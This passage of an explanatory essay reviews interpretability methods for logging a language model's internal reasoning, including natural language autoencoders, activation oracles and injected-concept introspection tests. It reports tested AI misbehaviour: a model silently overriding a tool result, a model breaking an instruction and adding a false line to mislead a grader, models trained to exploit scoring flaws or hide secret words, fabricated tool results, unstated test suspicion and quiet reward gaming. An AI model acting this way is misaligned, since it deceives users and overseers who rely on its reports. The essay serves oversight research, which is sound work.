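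The score does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text from Claude Opus 4.5, which had read short passages and written what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. After this stage, the share recovered was 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The descriptions began as one model's guesses about another's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

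### What the descriptions have revealed

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it on an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The user asked it to run code to find the answer, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Anyone who compared the logged result with Claude's output could see that they differed, but not why.

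The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and then used its own answer instead of the tool's 492. They mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy at that point, rather than planning to deceive the user. They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature from a sparse autoencoder contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while Claude read the problem, and this early answer influenced the final one more strongly than the tool's result did.

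The descriptions can also include things a model leaves out of its text. Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros in a script, used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, which Claude's text never mentioned. In another test, the researchers gave AI investigators a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this. With the descriptions, the investigators could identify the cause of its behavior without seeing its training data. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how the models' activations differed from those of the original models.

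Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned such a suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those 10 Claude never expressed the suspicion in writing. But on a blackmail test, the suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in Claude's own text, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. A developer who read only the activations would have missed some suspicions that Claude had written down.

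Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme and claims that recur at several tokens are more often right, so the researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes. They could confirm this pattern only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and don't know whether it holds for claims about what the model was thinking.

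Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the errors by having an AI judge reward accurate claims and penalise false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vaguer. Using the judge only for a short period at the end of training worked better.

### The cost of a full log

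The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token response at just one layer would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for longer transcripts. The descriptions also depend on the layer. For the model that exploited flaws in its scoring, descriptions from a layer near the middle referred to those flaws, but descriptions from a later layer didn't.

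One way to save money is to average the activations over a window of neighbouring tokens and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on a small model, Qwen3-8B, in office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They selected cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Averaging made the fabrication easier to detect, as long as the window stayed within the fabricated passage. But it made a secret word harder to find in models trained to hide one, because the word was clearest at a single token. An operator would have to choose the window's width before knowing what there was to find.

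### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training these models on several tasks, including answering questions with known answers and predicting the text around an activation. The operator of a travel assistant could ask an oracle whether the planner had considered a promotion, rather than rely on a verbalizer to mention it. Oracles suit a search for a few dangerous goals, but a natural language autoencoder is better for an open-ended log.

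The drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian before the reply began. Those descriptions led Anthropic to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether Claude took the user for a Russian speaker, a "yes" might have been only a plausible guess. When they trained their own oracles with a fairly simple method, rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%.

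An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and infer the answer from that text, which anyone with the transcript could do. A "no" from an oracle also doesn't show that a concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

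### Can models describe their own activations?

Asking the model itself would be simpler, but a log made this way would again depend on its cooperation. To check the model's answer, researchers need to know something about its activations, which they can ensure by adding a known pattern to them. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, extracted the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread", added it to a Claude model's activations, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

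At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey calls a self-description "grounded" if it causally depends on the internal state it describes. The experiment shows that such descriptions are possible, but most attempts failed. After one injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

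In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activations, it answered that the word was intentional. The second answer depended on a real internal state but was false, because the model hadn't written the word.

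Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. One, a Qwen model, detected an injection in 4–54% of coherent responses but identified the concept in only 1–14%, depending on the layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, which is hard to explain if the model had partial access to it. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept less often at many layers.

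Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then fill in the content by other means. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices. Even the detection needs careful controls, because at one setting the injection also led the Qwen model to say in 29% of responses that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often than that. A monitor might use such self-reports to decide where to look, but they are a poor source for log entries.

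### Does accurate rebuilding make a description true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify it. Suppose a text describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If someone replaced the rest with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of which explanation was true.

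The deletion tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give some evidence that the score reflects whether a description's claims are true. Removing true claims worsened the rebuilt activations more than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a weaker connection in a published natural language autoencoder for another Qwen model. The autoencoder rebuilt activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance. But when Dingeto replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, only about 2% of the replacements clearly affected the score. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information known to be present. The gist of each description seems to have accounted for most of the score.

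Dingeto also trained small artificial systems in which the correct content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes made up of false statements that the reconstructor had learned to use as signals. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own systems, where rewording the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. But rewording might not expose the kind of code Dingeto found, since a careful paraphrase would keep the false statements.

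An independent probe can provide a better check of the verbalizer's claims. Dingeto trained a small language model so that probes could easily detect certain words in its activations. A new probe could then distinguish the verbalizer's true claims about those words from its false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the special training (0.5 is chance). The drawback, which Chalmers found in probes generally, is that developers have to decide in advance what to detect.

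### Changing the state that the text describes

Even a true description may concern a state that had no effect on the output. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the state while keeping the prompt the same. For example, a description of the travel assistant's planner might be "the 11:40 is promoted, so recommend it." Researchers could change "promoted" to "not promoted", have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and add the difference to the planner's activations. If the description is right, the planner should recommend the 11:40 less often. A random change of the same size should have less effect, and so should an edit to an irrelevant detail. Holding the planner's reasoning trace fixed would again separate a direct effect from an effect through the trace.

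Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this kind of edit on a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and added the resulting difference to Claude's activations. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt "mouse" version had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when done at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

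The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the change may have just made the model more likely to write it. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second test in which they asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations at one token, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

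Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that the added difference might work like an instruction that even numbers are penalised. The state could then be a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, rather than a belief. A monitor may only need to know that information about a reward is affecting the answer. A thought log that labelled the entry "belief" would need more evidence, such as the same state affecting other decisions as that belief would.

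Researchers can also change an internal feature directly. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which other researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer became "Sacramento", as their explanation predicted. This supports a causal link between two steps, which is what Chalmers wanted from reason logging. However, the experiment took a lot of human work for a single prompt.

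In the tests of whether Claude suspected it was being evaluated, the researchers pushed its activations towards or away from that suspicion, and the descriptions changed as expected. This shows that the descriptions depended on the activations, but not that the suspicion affected what Claude did. Šekrst and Geld add that a state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looked could have produced the same results.

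Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected thousands of surprising model behaviours on ordinary prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one. An AI predictor then judged whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. This held for both main models studied and for predictors from three companies.

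The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. If so, better verbalizers won't solve the problem. An operator who suspects that a promotion affected a recommendation can remove the promotion from the database and run the request again, without reading any activations. That isn't possible for a goal the model acquired in training, because there is nothing in the prompt to remove.
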